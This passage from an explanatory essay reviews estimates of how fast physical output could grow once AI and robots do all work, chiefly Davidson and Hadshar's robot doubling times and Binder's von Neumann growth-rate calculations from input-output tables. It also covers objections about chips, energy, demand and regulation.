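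In their account, AI first directs human workers, for example by watching through the workers' phones and advising them. They guessed that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, firms would become about three times as productive, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. The last factor is doubtful, since twice as many manual workers would have to share the same machines. Robots would then replace the workers, and eventually machines built at the scale of molecules might replace the robots.

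For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimated the doubling time in two ways. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much as they own. Running factories day and night under expert AI management might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate, which they trusted less, starts from a single robot. If it costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, it pays for itself in five months. Because new factories must also be built quickly, the estimate rises to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in robot production brings it back to about one.

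In their main text, the first doublings take about a year, but in their appendix the final estimate is "a few years". The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. They also expected robots to become cheaper with experience, as products in other industries have, which would accelerate growth and could eventually shrink doubling times to days or weeks. That projection is much weaker than the estimate for the first doublings because it extends the cost trends to a billionfold increase in the number of humanoid robots.

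Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and William MacAskill, argues that the case for runaway feedback is stronger in physical industry than in software. One difference is that software progress fades if r is below 1, whereas the number of robots that copy themselves can keep growing at a constant rate without new ideas.

### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

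Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate covers only manufacturing, but factories also need electricity and ore from industries that have a lot of their own equipment. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes the whole supply chain. The series grew out of a project that Karnofsky started, and Constantin Arnscheidt and Adin Richards did much of the earlier work.

Binder used input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The US government's latest detailed tables cover 2017, and companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds. An economy that reinvests everything it makes has a maximum growth rate, called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it.

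To see how the calculation works, suppose an economy has only two industries, machines and electricity, and that robots do all the work and count as machines. To make 100 machines a year, the factories need 100 machines and 20 units of electricity. Power stations need five machines to produce each unit, or another 100 machines, so the economy needs 200 in total. If 5% of the stock wears out each year, 10 of the new machines are replacements, and the other 90 enlarge the stock by 45%.

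The 90 extra machines must be split equally between the factories and the power stations. If the factories got more, they would run short of electricity, and if the power stations got more, some electricity would go to waste. With an equal split, both industries grow at 0.45 a year, the von Neumann growth rate. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, or about a year and a half.

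The rate is sensitive to the example's assumptions. If everything ran twice as many hours, 100 machines would do the work of 200, and the rate would rise to 0.95. If power stations needed ten machines for each unit of electricity, the economy would need 300 machines, and the rate would fall to 0.28. Electricity is a small part of this economy's output, but it has a large effect on growth because it takes so many machines to produce.

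### Binder's results

Binder did the same calculation with 398 industries. He assumed that robots and computers replace all workers and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and computing needs match Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain. The table gives the growth rate and, in brackets, the doubling time.

| How hard equipment works | Central cost of robots and computing | Ten times the cost |
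|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full capacity within present shifts | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the year | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

Binder's main growth rate is 0.788 a year, assuming equipment runs around the clock. At that rate, output doubles in about ten and a half months and grows 2.2-fold in a year. In his pessimistic case, with equipment used as much as it is now, output doubles in just over two years. On 9 May 2026 he revised his assumptions about robots and computing to make them more realistic, which made the rates slightly lower than in his first version.

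Robot prices matter less than one might expect because robots are a small part of such an economy. Its growth rate depends mainly on the machines and buildings used to make other machines and buildings. At the central setting, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%, while construction grows from 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

Several things slow this economy down. When Binder doubled the equipment needed for mining and fossil fuels, the growth rate fell from 0.79 to 0.70. Allowing an average delay of six months before buildings come into use, and one month for equipment, brought it to 0.59. People would also consume part of the output, and with a standard model of how much they choose to save, the rate was 0.32, so output doubled in about 2.2 years.

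*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a later article for general readers, gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This appears to leave out the delays and the more expensive materials, since half of 0.59 gives a doubling time of about 28 months. At the 20% saving rate that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, even the main figure of 0.788 falls to about 0.16 a year, or 17% growth. Binder expected much higher saving, because investment would be so profitable and countries and companies would be competing.

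### The transition from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools, so it could not start doubling every year as soon as AI could do all the work. Binder modelled the transition with a simpler 71-industry table and found that overall production would take several years to double. Electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two.

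Even if world output grew as fast as electricity, the first doubling, at about 19% a year, would fall short of Davidson's 30% threshold. The second would be faster, at about 41% a year. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Binder thought factories might hire more people during the boom.

He also thought the long-run rate was too low, because manufacturers chose their 2017 methods when workers were expensive. Older methods often use more labour and less equipment, which suits an economy where labour is nearly free. When he let industries choose the cheaper method, remove offices and other things that only people need, and use less durable equipment, his central estimate rose to between 1 and 2 a year. He was much less sure of some of these adjustments than of the original calculation.

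### What the result is about

Binder made a different kind of claim from the one Open Philanthropy's researchers made in 2020 and 2021. Roodman's curve came with dates, while Binder's result is that physical output could double roughly every year if machines can do all the work. He gives no date for full automation and wrote that nobody knows whether it will come in 2030 or 2050, so ordinary growth in the 2020s is almost no evidence against his result. He also wrote that current AI is not close to doing everything people do, and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

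The result also concerns physical output, such as steel, electricity and machines, not gross world product (GWP). Binder did not convert it into GDP, because the prices needed for the conversion would change drastically. Cheap goods could become a small part of spending, like food in Benjamin Jones's example, and measured GDP could then grow much more slowly than the quantity of goods. Steel and electricity output could therefore double every year without GWP growth reaching Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours would be a better test of Binder's forecast than GWP.

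Like Cunningham, Binder concluded that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. He also calculated that neither resource shortages nor construction delays could slow growth under full automation to the rates these economists forecast. Binder's conclusion about the economists is less clearly true of forecasters who expect automation but doubt that people would reinvest most of the output or let the machines spread.

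### Chips, energy and materials

One reader of the series thought advanced chips might be the main obstacle, because chip factories are complex and slow to build, and doubling chip output every year with current technology might be very hard. Binder replied that chips would be a small share of all the equipment needed, and that spending more on their production could make up for long delays. He had not studied the question in detail, and he accepted that his tables might hide the problem by counting chipmaking as part of a larger industry.

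Binder's case with costs ten times higher covers only part of this worry, because it makes computing more expensive but still assumes that chip factories can expand as quickly as other factories. The cost could also be more than ten times higher, since Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude. Recent growth in sales of AI computing power does not settle the matter, because much of it comes from better chips, and Binder's model allows no improvement in technology.

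Energy limits growth more than metals do. Making mining of copper, nickel, lead and zinc ten times as equipment-intensive lowers the growth rate only from 0.788 to 0.770, while doing the same for oil and gas lowers it to 0.410. Building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder therefore estimated growth rates for an economy that runs on electricity from other sources, getting 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, using projected costs for 2030. At these rates the economy would double in about a year and a half.

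The solar figure assumes four hours of storage. A reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More batteries would lower the rate further, though the nuclear figure does not depend on them. His calculation supports slower growth, with doubling times closer to two years than one, but gives little reason to expect shortages of energy or metal to stop it.

### Demand, people and governments

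Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder replied that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, or between five and six years at 20 months each. After that, consumer demand would have to come from new kinds of goods, and the forecast depends on companies and governments wanting expansion for its own sake. Binder mentioned military power as a motive, because a country with a two-year lead would have four times its rival's production if output doubled every year. This motive is plausible, but it makes the later doublings depend more on politics than on the input-output tables.

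Some tasks might still need people. Binder replied that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. He expected AI to learn the last tasks by then. The 20-fold figure is right if people can switch jobs freely, but the gain is much smaller if they cannot, as the debate over bottlenecks shows. A former lorry driver, for example, may not be able to do a skilled task that AI cannot do.

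Governments might ban the machines. Binder argued, much as Davidson had in answer to Benjamin Jones, that regulation would slow the change but probably could not stop it, because "someone would say yes". Countries do have an incentive to say yes, but they would also need advanced chips. Only a few companies can make these, so a small group of governments might be able to hold back everyone else, though their agreement would have to last as long as the incentive did.

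Vasco Grilo (2026) raised a more general objection in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post sharing Fin Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder. He thought Binder's article showed that an industrial explosion is possible but offered "very little about its likelihood". The von Neumann rate is the maximum growth rate under stated conditions. Binder did not estimate the probability that AI will become able to do all the work, that governments will allow it, or that owners will reinvest most of what their machines produce. A reader could therefore accept every number in his tables and still put the chance of annual doublings this century at 5% or at 80%.
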